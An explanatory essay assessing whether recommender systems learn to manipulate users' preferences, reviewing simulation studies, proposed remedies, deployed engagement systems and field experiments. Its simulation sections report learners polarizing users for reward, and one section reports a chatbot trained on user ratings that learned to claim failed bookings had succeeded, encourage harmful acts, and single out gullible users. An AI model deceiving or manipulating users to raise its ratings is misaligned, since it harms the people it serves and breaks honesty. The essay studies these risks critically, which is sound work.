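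The claim that people with extreme views click more needs data. Someone with extreme views may be very predictable partly because they never click on anything from the other side, which earns the platform nothing. A moderate who reads every story about local schools also clicks reliably. Even if extremists do click more, we would need separate evidence that a feed can turn moderates into extremists rather than just find people who were already extreme.

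Russell then goes much further, listing the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract that supports democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he grants that the algorithms had "a helping hand from some humans". An experiment that found a feed had shifted people's opinions would support the claim about individuals, but it wouldn't show that such shifts had caused any of these events. That would require evidence that the effects were large enough across a whole country, and a way to separate them from economic troubles, party politics and everything else that changed in those years.

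He has since been more careful in his claims about politics. In the interview, he called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. He is still as confident as ever about the mechanism, and the same essay states flatly that these algorithms will learn to manipulate people to make their clicking more predictable.

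## Do learning systems find this strategy in simulations?

Learning systems have found this strategy in several simulations designed so that they could change the user and get more reward by doing so. In some of these, even systems meant to maximize only immediate reward found it. But a programmer decides how simulated users respond to what they see, so these experiments are better evidence about learning systems than about people.

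### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) supplied much of the vocabulary for this work. Most machine learning methods assume that the data a model receives in use will resemble its training data. A *distributional shift* is a change in the data a model receives, and it is *auto-induced* when the model's own behaviour caused it. A news recommender can change who uses the site, by driving some readers away and attracting others, or change what the remaining readers click on. Such shifts aren't always bad. For example, a collision-warning system for drivers changes its own data whenever it prevents a collision.

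An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of too little data or bad luck.

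Developers routinely hide incentives from the systems they train. For example, a model could get a perfect score by memorizing the answers to its final test, so developers withhold those answers during training. Krueger and colleagues worried that engineers might accidentally reveal an incentive to a system by changing how it learns, even if its objective stays the same.

### A guessing game with a loophole

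They checked for this with what software engineers call a unit test, a small program that looks for one fault. At every step, a learner guesses two random numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. Its penalty is the square of each error, so the best guess for both is zero. The loophole is that guessing more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero on the next step.

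Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero for both has an average penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If it instead always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number, the penalty for that number rises by about 0.5² = 0.25, but the penalty for the first number disappears, so the total falls to about 1.25. The learner does better overall, even though guessing zero would always have done better on the current step.

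Ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the current penalty, so the guesses stayed near zero. Without changing the penalty, the researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the guesses often rose above 0.5. A copy that happens to guess high makes its own next step easier and scores well at the next comparison, so the selection step duplicates it. No copy has to plan this, just as a company's A/B tests can favour a feed that changes its users without anyone intending it.

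In a second test, the learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point on the next step. The researchers set γ, the weight on future rewards, to 0, so the learner should have defected every time. Population-based training again led to cooperation. Q-learning alone, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, led to cooperation most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A Q-learner usually repeats its last choice, so when it cooperates it often also receives the point from having cooperated before, which makes cooperating look about as good as defecting. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a myopic system, although the Q-learner cooperated only when the researchers arranged a favourable start.

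### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a level of interest in each type of article, and a level of loyalty that determines how often those users visit. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's type then always rises, and their interest in other types falls. Their loyalty changes according to how much they liked the top article.

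The recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict clicks. Its score was the accuracy of those predictions, so this experiment is about making users predictable, not about getting more clicks from them. When the researchers added population-based training with 20 copies, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

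The researchers compared systems at equal accuracy because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which alone might have explained the larger changes. Above 60 percent accuracy, users changed more under population-based training, and at low accuracy they changed less. This pattern depended on the site starting with a fairly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests. The researchers stress that users change in the simulation "by construction", and they claim only that a different training method increased the change.

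They also proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several copies of a learner train in separate copies of the world, and each one moves to a different world at every step. If a learner accepts a loss to make its world easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both small tests, but with ten copies and a selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

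Context swapping failed on the news site. The researchers say this is because the simulated readerships start out identical but drift apart, so the best recommendation in one world may be wrong in another. Swapping mainly slowed ordinary learning and made no clear difference to how much users changed under population-based training.

### Polarizing users in thirty recommendations

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested a recommender that did look ahead. They define user tampering as a system manipulating a user's opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if changing the user would raise the system's expected reward. A system *exploits* it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

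Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A user on the strong left starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two. The simulation also includes moderate left-wing users, centrists, and right-wing users whose click probabilities mirror those on the left. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The researchers based this rule on a field experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

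Suppose each right-wing article shown to the user on the strong left multiplies their chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.1, a number invented for this example. Showing 30 left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first would produce only 0.7 expected clicks, but it would raise the chance to its limit of 0.75. The 23 left-wing articles that followed would then produce 17.25, for a total of about 18.

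The Q-learning system found a policy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists don't change in this simulation, and the system showed them what they liked. It used the same three phases on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

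A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning system kept arriving at the polarizing policy although a safer one did about as well. The result could also mean that tampering added little reward. But both interpretations are uncertain, because about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side and would have polarized partisans too. A cleaner comparison would follow the researchers' own definition and retrain the system in a simulation where users don't change.

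They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, so their result mostly shows that polarizing people was the best policy in their simulation. Whether a large neural network would find such a policy among millions of users and posts is a harder question, and they recommend testing deep Q-learning next. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), used the same polarization effect to study a different danger, in which a platform rewards its recommender for shifting opinions on purpose.

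### Tastes as directions

Carroll and colleagues asked whether a platform could detect such a strategy before releasing a new recommender. They represent a user's preferences and each item as vectors, or lists of numbers. Engagement is the dot product of the two, the multiply-and-add score from Narayanan's toy example. In their experiment, tastes are directions on a circle. With vectors of length one, an item pointing the same way as the user's taste scores 1, an item at right angles scores 0, and an opposite one scores −1.

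At each step, the simulated users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, but give some weight to what they like now. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. All users start near 130 degrees, away from the centres of both regions.

A platform can't see people's preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on data a platform would have, namely which items it offered and which ones people chose. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The network estimated each user's next preferences from their history, and the researchers checked those estimates against the user's next choice. The network was almost as accurate as a calculation that used the true rules. It could also predict how users would change under a recommender that had produced none of the data. But the researchers had to assume they knew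 how people with given tastes choose from a list.

Deciding which changes are bad is harder than predicting them. Carroll and colleagues start with two "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change, and the other is whatever would happen under a random recommender, which they treat as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. They then score the items a user chose separately by the user's current tastes, the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed.

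| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning drove users into one region of the circle, and the myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. Reinforcement learning's total score was 35 percent worse than the myopic system's, which was 40 percent worse than that of reinforcement learning with a penalty for unsafe shifts.

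The penalized system ranked first, but on the same total it was trained to maximize. On engagement alone, which is all that most platforms would measure, unpenalized reinforcement learning did best, 31 percent ahead of the myopic system. The penalized system's engagement was about 30 percent lower than that of unpenalized reinforcement learning, a difference the researchers call slight, though a company might disagree.

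A real platform would also have to rely on a learned model of its users, and the model here overestimated the worst system's total. That system, which used unpenalized reinforcement learning trained on responses simulated by the model, had a true total of 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. The model still ranked the penalized system higher. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the incentive to manipulate people would lead reinforcement learning to do so, and that real settings may differ.

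### Four rules for changing a user

The strategy a learning system finds depends on the rule the designers chose for how simulated users' preferences change. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analysed a different rule mathematically. In their model, users' preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to the strength of the feeling. A recommender can then maximize ratings almost trivially, by picking any item the user likes even slightly and repeating it. If the user's liking for the item starts at 0.1 on a scale that ends at 1, and the step size for each viewing is 0.1, their formula puts the liking above 0.99 after 50 viewings.

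| Study | How users change | Strategy that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | They become more interested in any topic the site shows them, and visit more if they like it | Concentrate on users and topics that are easy to predict |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Opposing articles make partisans click their own side more | Show opposing articles first |
| Carroll and colleagues | They adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy | Lead them to tastes that make their choices less random |
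| Dean and Morgenstern | They move towards what they like and away from what they dislike | Repeat one item they already like |

Some of these rules contradict each other. A right-wing article makes a left-wing reader more interested in right-wing articles under the first rule, and more interested in left-wing ones under the second. A recommender that learned to polarize people under one rule would affect them quite differently under the other. But across the simulations, if the feed changes people's tastes and some tastes produce a higher score, a strong enough learner can find a way to raise its score by changing those tastes.

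In most simulations, users passively accept the feed's influence. The more recent *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences. In the related *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a simulated user who always clicks at the same rate drifts furthest from their original opinion. One who steadily clicks less returns to it, and one who clicks less only when needed keeps the drift within a chosen limit. Some participants in the music-player study described similar caution.

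Another approach replaces the equations with language models that play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 such users only action and horror films. They gradually rated these genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. This resembles the human tendency to like familiar things. But the model may have learned that tendency from text written by people, so its agreement with the theory is weak evidence about how viewers change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommenders, notes more generally that modelling choices critically shape simulation results.

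### Can designers remove the incentive?

The simplest fix is to keep recommenders myopic. The cooperation test shows that this takes more than setting γ to 0, because another part of the training process can still make future rewards influence what the system learns. Even a truly myopic system can change people as a side effect, as the system on the circle did. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that shortening the horizon can remove some incentives to influence people while creating others.

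Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let a system plan ahead but give it no credit for results it gets by changing the user. Their example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in. They instead score the robot's plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. Pushing then gains the robot nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot uses the short path.

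For a recommender, this means scoring each recommendation as if tastes would develop as they would have anyway. Designers can estimate that development by freezing the user's current tastes, simulating a random feed, or making a simple forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on the news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. Each slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Context swapping looked good at first but eventually led to more change than no repair.

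None of the three stopped the change, because even random recommendations alter users in that simulation. Accurate ones alter them more, since they keep showing the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is safe only when unintended changes are unlikely to do harm. Their example is a person for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalizing. Estimating what would have happened anyway is also difficult, and beyond a single step, experiments can't determine it without further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a frozen model of tastes goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, the system will keep making recommendations based on their old tastes.

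Carroll and colleagues penalize preference shifts directly, which also penalizes changes that people would welcome. Their comparison with a random feed is questionable too. In their simulation, the random feed moved users towards the opposite region from the one where the recommenders took them, and it is hard to see why that drift should count as natural. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can keep tastes roughly constant by mixing items whose effects cancel out, if the catalogue is varied enough. But this method would give little help to someone who wants to develop new tastes.

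All these repairs require choosing which version of a person counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 by his present values and each later one scores 100 by his new ones, so exposing him comes out ahead over three rounds. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement score outcomes in the same way, because each click comes from the person as he is at that moment. A system that judges everything by Bob's initial values will protect him, but it will also keep feeding conspiracy theories to someone who believed them from the start. The researchers compared eight ways to define such a system's goal. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would do nothing in many situations.

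In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin propose finding out which preferences people want to have. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helpful. They suggest that a system could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

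They think these higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could try to change the higher-level preferences too. If Bob became a conspiracy theorist, he might then be glad he had, so his answer could depend on when the system asked him. Asking for consent in advance also requires accurately predicting how each recommendation will affect the person.

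### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found related behaviour in chatbots. They compare chatbots to recommenders because both can learn from repeated deployment or from simulated users, and companies have commercial reasons to maximize satisfaction with both.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes an experiment that repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The chatbot talked to users with personal problems, answered political questions, gave advice on risky decisions and tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Within a few rounds of training, it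 learned to claim that bookings had succeeded, or to make users doubt whether they should travel. It also learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted to do these things and rewarded encouragement.

The researchers then made only a minority of users in the personal conversations responsive to such encouragement. Even when this group was 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave harmful answers mainly to them. This resembles the simulated political recommender, which first determined what kind of user it had. The descriptions were fairly strong clues, however, because the researchers had asked for ones that implied these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

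Most of these results show the chatbot exploiting users as they are rather than changing them. The personal and political conversations had only one exchange, so the chatbot couldn't gain anything by changing what someone would want later. The advice on risky decisions matches Russell's argument most closely. In those conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. More users then went ahead, enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The researchers had built that enjoyment into the simulation, and call this part of the setup unrealistic.

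Neither remedy tested was reliable. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users in subtler ways. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often did no worse than the original, and some did better.

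## Do deployed recommenders plan for a user's future behaviour?

Some deployed recommenders do plan for a user's future behaviour, within limits. Several companies have trained recommenders on rewards that arrive hours, days or many visits after a recommendation, usually to make people come back more often. The published accounts don't show any of these systems planning to change what people like. To plan such a change, a system would need a reward that counts outcomes far in the future, inputs that reveal how the user is changing, and choices that can affect the user's tastes. Real systems tend to fall short on at least one of these.

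### Whether to send a notification

Facebook used reinforcement learning early on to decide when to send people notifications. Before that, it used supervised models to predict whether someone would click a notification or go on to a meaningful interaction, and chose what to send using a weighted sum of those predictions. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that this approach missed effects that appear long after the decision or that nobody can trace to a single notification.

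For some types of notification, Facebook replaced its old method with a Q-learning network that chooses between sending a notification and dropping it. The network is rewarded when the person is active on Facebook and penalized for each notification sent. It estimates the total future reward after each action, and the notification is sent if the estimate for sending exceeds the estimate for dropping by more than a threshold. Another program adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to what it was before, so the network can't outperform the old method just by sending more.

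A version of the system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from data covering several weeks. That is a fairly long period, but the system only decides whether to send someone a notification. Its decisions might build or weaken a habit of opening the app, and they have little influence on hobbies or opinions.

Other companies followed. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Twitter system that planned over several days. It sent fewer notifications than the company's existing rules did, but people opened a larger share of them and used Twitter just as much. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) reports a fully deployed LinkedIn system that engineers trained and tested within a single week. According to the paper, they went no further because of the resources needed to measure engagement over a year.

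### Choosing videos at YouTube

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used reinforcement learning to choose candidate videos for YouTube. Their system was one of many that proposed candidates, which a separate model then ranked. REINFORCE, the training method, makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it. Here the rewards reflected what users did with the videos and were added up over 4 to 10 hours.

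Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested a system called SlateQ on YouTube's homepage. The existing ranker scored videos partly by the engagement it expected immediately. SlateQ replaced that part with an estimate of engagement over the user's coming visits, up to a limit of several days that the paper doesn't disclose. Since people may return after an hour or a week, the discount depends on elapsed time:

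weight of later engagement = γ^(elapsed time / c)

c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day (invented values), engagement a week later would count 0.9⁷ (about 0.48) times as much as engagement now.

### Kuaishou's automatic weights

X's employees choose the weights in its ranking function. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, used reinforcement learning to set similar weights. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sets eight weights each time a user requests videos. The weights apply to predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

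The Kuaishou system receives reward for watch time, interactions, and shortening the time until the user next opens the app. It gives each session 0.95 times the weight of the one before, so a return 14 sessions from now counts about half as much as the next one. Fourteen sessions take two weeks for someone who opens the app once a day and less than three days for someone who opens it five times a day.

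Cai and colleagues also measured the effect of the longer horizon in a simulator built from recorded data. With a stripped-down version that counted only the next return, simulated users came back after 2.001 days on average. Counting later returns as well reduced the average to 1.961 days. The full system, which had several other refinements, reduced it to 1.892 days, so the longer horizon accounted for only part of the improvement.

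### Long-term goals without reinforcement learning

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, now uses ordinary supervised prediction to pursue a long-term goal. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) consider reinforcement learning hard to run in production, partly because it needs a lot of data and its rewards may not suit every part of the site.

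They instead looked for behaviour that comes before a lasting rise in use. They studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, only about 4 percent of whom were then active at least three days a week for the next two. People who saved pins or followed one pin to the next in depth were more likely to make that change, while those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, after the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen.

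Pinterest's models now predict some of these deeper actions, but only up to the end of the session, and the ranking function weights those predictions. The engineers, rather than the models, linked these actions to users returning in the following weeks. That link is a correlation, so people who save more pins might have returned anyway.

Another Pinterest reward comes closer to Russell's concern. During training, a pin counts double if the user engages with it and it is unlike their established interests. Wang and colleagues call this reward a proxy for "expanding user intent". In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18 percent. The reward deliberately gives the system an incentive to broaden what people engage with, but the system may do this by finding interests they already had rather than creating new ones, which is the ambiguity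 Freitas-Groff raised. Many users would probably welcome either result.

Other new systems use reinforcement learning for much shorter-term goals. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The system is updated daily through reinforcement learning, with clicks as the reward. In a test of the whole system, the share of users who returned within seven days still rose by 3.73 percent, so a rise in retention doesn't show that a system planned for it.

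*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, learn to agree with another model's scores instead of maximizing long-term reward. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), which reports live tests of an industrial recommender, warns that higher scores from such a model don't necessarily bring more engagement.

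Matveev and colleagues built a system that literally plans. It simulates how a listener would respond to the songs that might come next, then picks the song with the highest predicted total reward over the session. They tested it on recorded music data, not on live users.

### What the gains show

| System | How far ahead | What it observes about the user | Result of live test |
|---|---|---|---|
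| Facebook notifications | Not stated | Features of the person | "Significant" improvement, no size given |
| YouTube candidates | 4–10 hours | Past videos and responses | 0.85% more watch time |
| YouTube homepage (SlateQ) | Undisclosed number of days | Profile and past behaviour | Significantly more engagement, shown only in a chart |
| Kuaishou weights | Many sessions, discounted by 0.95 each | Profile, statistics on past behaviour, last three requests | 0.45% more app opens, 0.2% more daily users |
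| Pinterest deeper sessions | Rest of the session | Past engagement | 0.36% more sessions with a meaningful action, 0.1% more weekly users |

The 0.85 percent gain at YouTube came from correcting for the several videos it recommends at once. Both versions in that test used the same reward over the same period, so the gain doesn't measure the value of looking ahead. SlateQ provides better evidence, because it produced more engagement over three weeks than a myopic system with the same inputs and network structure.

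But a system can gain by looking ahead without changing anyone's tastes. It might show the first part of a series because people who watch it tend to watch the second, or avoid a tempting video that makes people close the app. Over 4 to 10 hours, these effects seem more likely to matter than a change in anyone's political outlook.

The systems' inputs also limit what they can plan for. When a user clicks a video, SlateQ learns from the engagement that immediately follows and from its own estimate of the next visit's value. That estimate depends on what the system has recorded about the user. If two people have identical records, they get the same estimate, even if the video has given one of them a new taste for conspiracy theories. The video therefore gets no credit for later visits resulting from that taste until the taste shows up in the record. Kuaishou's system learns about future sessions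 in the same way. Its detailed record covers only the last three requests, although its longer-term statistics may also change as tastes do.

YouTube's REINFORCE system avoids this problem because it adds up the rewards that users actually produced. It can credit a video for a change that doesn't appear in the system's inputs, but only if the reward arrives within hours.

Gauci and colleagues built a tool that tests, before training, whether a system's actions affect any recorded feature that also predicts reward. A system fails a basic version of this test if no feature helps predict the user's next state. In that case, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement learning adds nothing to a supervised score.

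### A year with fewer notifications

A company can also select for long-term effects through its own experiments, whatever its models predict. For example, in a year-long Facebook test, one group received only the few notifications most relevant to them. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the company's data scientists, these people used Facebook less at first, but their use slowly recovered and after a year was higher than with the usual number of notifications.

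The data scientists' explanation was that people who were interrupted less opened the app more of their own accord. They had kept the test running on a hunch that happier users would eventually use Facebook more. If they had stopped after the initial drop, they would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

Meta has since designed its software to account for some later effects. Its undated page *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists a prediction of how likely someone is to turn off push notifications. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that penalizing repetitive notifications greatly reduced the number of notifications sent each day and raised the share that people clicked.

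### Thousands of tests a year

The notification test was unusually long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and these typically last between three days and three months. Engineers keep many of the winning versions and build the next ones on them.

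This process can favour a change in users that no model represents. Suppose a new ranking function lowers use by 0.3 percent in its first week, but the effect improves by 0.1 percentage points every week as people acquire a taste for what it shows. Engineers who test it for two weeks will see an average loss of 0.25 percent and reject it. If they test it for 13 weeks, they will see an average gain of 0.3 percent and keep it, even if the function itself takes no account of future behaviour.

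According to the workshop, real changes rarely reverse like this. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95 percent of them, it would have made the same decision at two weeks as at two months. If reversals are rare, there may be few opportunities to increase later engagement by giving some up now. But short tests can still select for versions that change people, as long as those versions raise engagement from the start.

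The evidence is also weakest for changes whose early results are bad. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to stop tests early when the results are obviously bad, so they would never see a later recovery. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily use, and many tests are shorter than that.

In the known cases where a longer test reversed the result, it favoured the better-quality feed. Facebook removed some quality rules, including a penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it was higher than the comparison group's. In both cases, a company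 that cared only about engagement would have chosen the better-quality feed if it had waited.

### Is this like population-based training?

A/B testing resembles population-based training in that both compare versions by results that arrive some time after the versions act, and both keep the winners. Population-based training replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, and in Krueger and colleagues' guessing game it led the learners to exploit the loophole.

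Copies in the guessing game stayed in their own worlds, so they kept benefiting from changes they had made, whereas a version in an A/B test keeps the same users only until the test ends. If the company then assigns everyone to new groups at random, the people a version has changed are spread across all the versions in the next test. This reshuffling is similar to context swapping, the remedy that moves learners between worlds. With it, testing should select only for changes to users that improve a version's results before the test ends.

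Engineers can also investigate why a version won. When Pinterest introduced a penalty for pins that people open and quickly abandon, the overall figures for its home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less often. The team found that the penalty's one-second cutoff didn't suit these users and changed it to half a second for them, after which the trend turned positive. Population-based training doesn't include this kind of investigation. The difference may shrink if companies automate more of this work, as *A/B Agent* (2026) proposes with an AI agent that revises strategies through industrial A/B tests.

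A/B testing may have selected for recommenders that change users' tastes, as population-based training did in simulation, but this is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to measure tastes in both groups at the end of many experiments, then check whether the versions that shifted tastes were more likely to win.

### Agents that plan for the user

Many researchers now study recommenders that explicitly plan. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys "agentic" recommenders, which use language models to break a goal into steps, call on tools such as search engines, remember the user and revise their suggestions. The survey places systems on a scale from level 0, a passive ranker, to level 6, a hypothetical society of agents. Its collection grew from about 30 papers in 2024 to more than 90 in 2025. Over 40 percent of the papers describe level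 4, a single agent that plans, and a growing share describe several agents working together.

These counts are of papers, so they don't show how many of the systems have real users. Lin and colleagues add that many of the systems still give users a ranked list. Most of the documented live systems are narrower. They decide whether to send a notification, adjust the weights in a formula or score the next few items.

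"Planning" also has a different meaning in this research. A typical task is to arrange a week's holiday within a budget and adapt when the weather changes. The agent plans how to meet the user's request, whereas Russell's argument is about a system that would plan how to change the user. One product could do both, because an agent that remembers a user across many sessions has the lasting record that Kuaishou's system mostly lacks. Its incentives would depend on whether the company trained it to complete the user's request or to bring the user back.

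## Do recommendations change what people like and choose?

A recommender can gain from changing people's tastes only if recommendations can change them. People choose differently when a feed shows them different things, but that doesn't prove their tastes have changed. Someone who watches more cooking videos because the first ten videos in the feed are about cooking may not like cooking videos any more than before.

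A change in someone's choices counts as a preference shift here if it lasts after the recommendations that caused it stop, and if neither new information nor easier access explains it. Suppose a music app recommends jazz to a random half of its users for a month, then gives everyone the same home page. If the first half still plays more jazz than the other half, the effect has lasted. But those users may play more because they now know some good jazz musicians or have a few albums saved, so a fair comparison would give the other half the same names and saved albums.

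The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because recommenders learn from what people play. If the app keeps suggesting jazz to people who played it during the experiment, the recommendations haven't really stopped.

The test is strict enough to exclude someone who came to love jazz by learning about it, even though many people would call that a change of taste. But it does separate the claim that feeds change what people want from the much safer claim that people choose from what they are shown.

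### Ratings that influence ratings

Some of the best-known laboratory evidence comes from *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues. They asked people to rate a television show or a joke after showing them the rating a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give. The researchers had made some of the predictions too high or too low, and people's own ratings moved in the same direction. This is an example of what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen.

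This shows that what people report liking is easy to influence. But a person who gives a joke four stars instead of three hasn't necessarily enjoyed it more, and we can't tell from the rating whether they would choose a similar joke a week later with no predicted rating beside it. The result matters more for the data that recommenders learn from, because when a system displays its predictions, the ratings it collects may partly reflect them.

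### Two weeks of podcasts

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on real listening choices in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. It involved 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page showed them a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". One group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. The other saw podcasts that a neural network picked, based mainly on the music they listened to.

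Personalized suggestions raised the average number of podcast streams per person by 28.9 percent, from about 0.077 to 0.099. Most people streamed no podcasts, whether or not their suggestions were personalized. Nearly all the increase came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast.

The researchers also measured how varied each person's listening was, using Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

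Entropy is calculated from s, the share of a person's listening in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5 percent lower with personalized suggestions. Listeners also became more different from one another. An earlier experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found roughly the opposite on both counts. Holtz and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures.

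The personalized group also streamed 10.5 percent more podcasts from parts of the app the experiment hadn't changed, such as search and the user's library, and their listening there was slightly less varied. The researchers took this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that someone who discovers a podcast on the home page can look it up again the next day.

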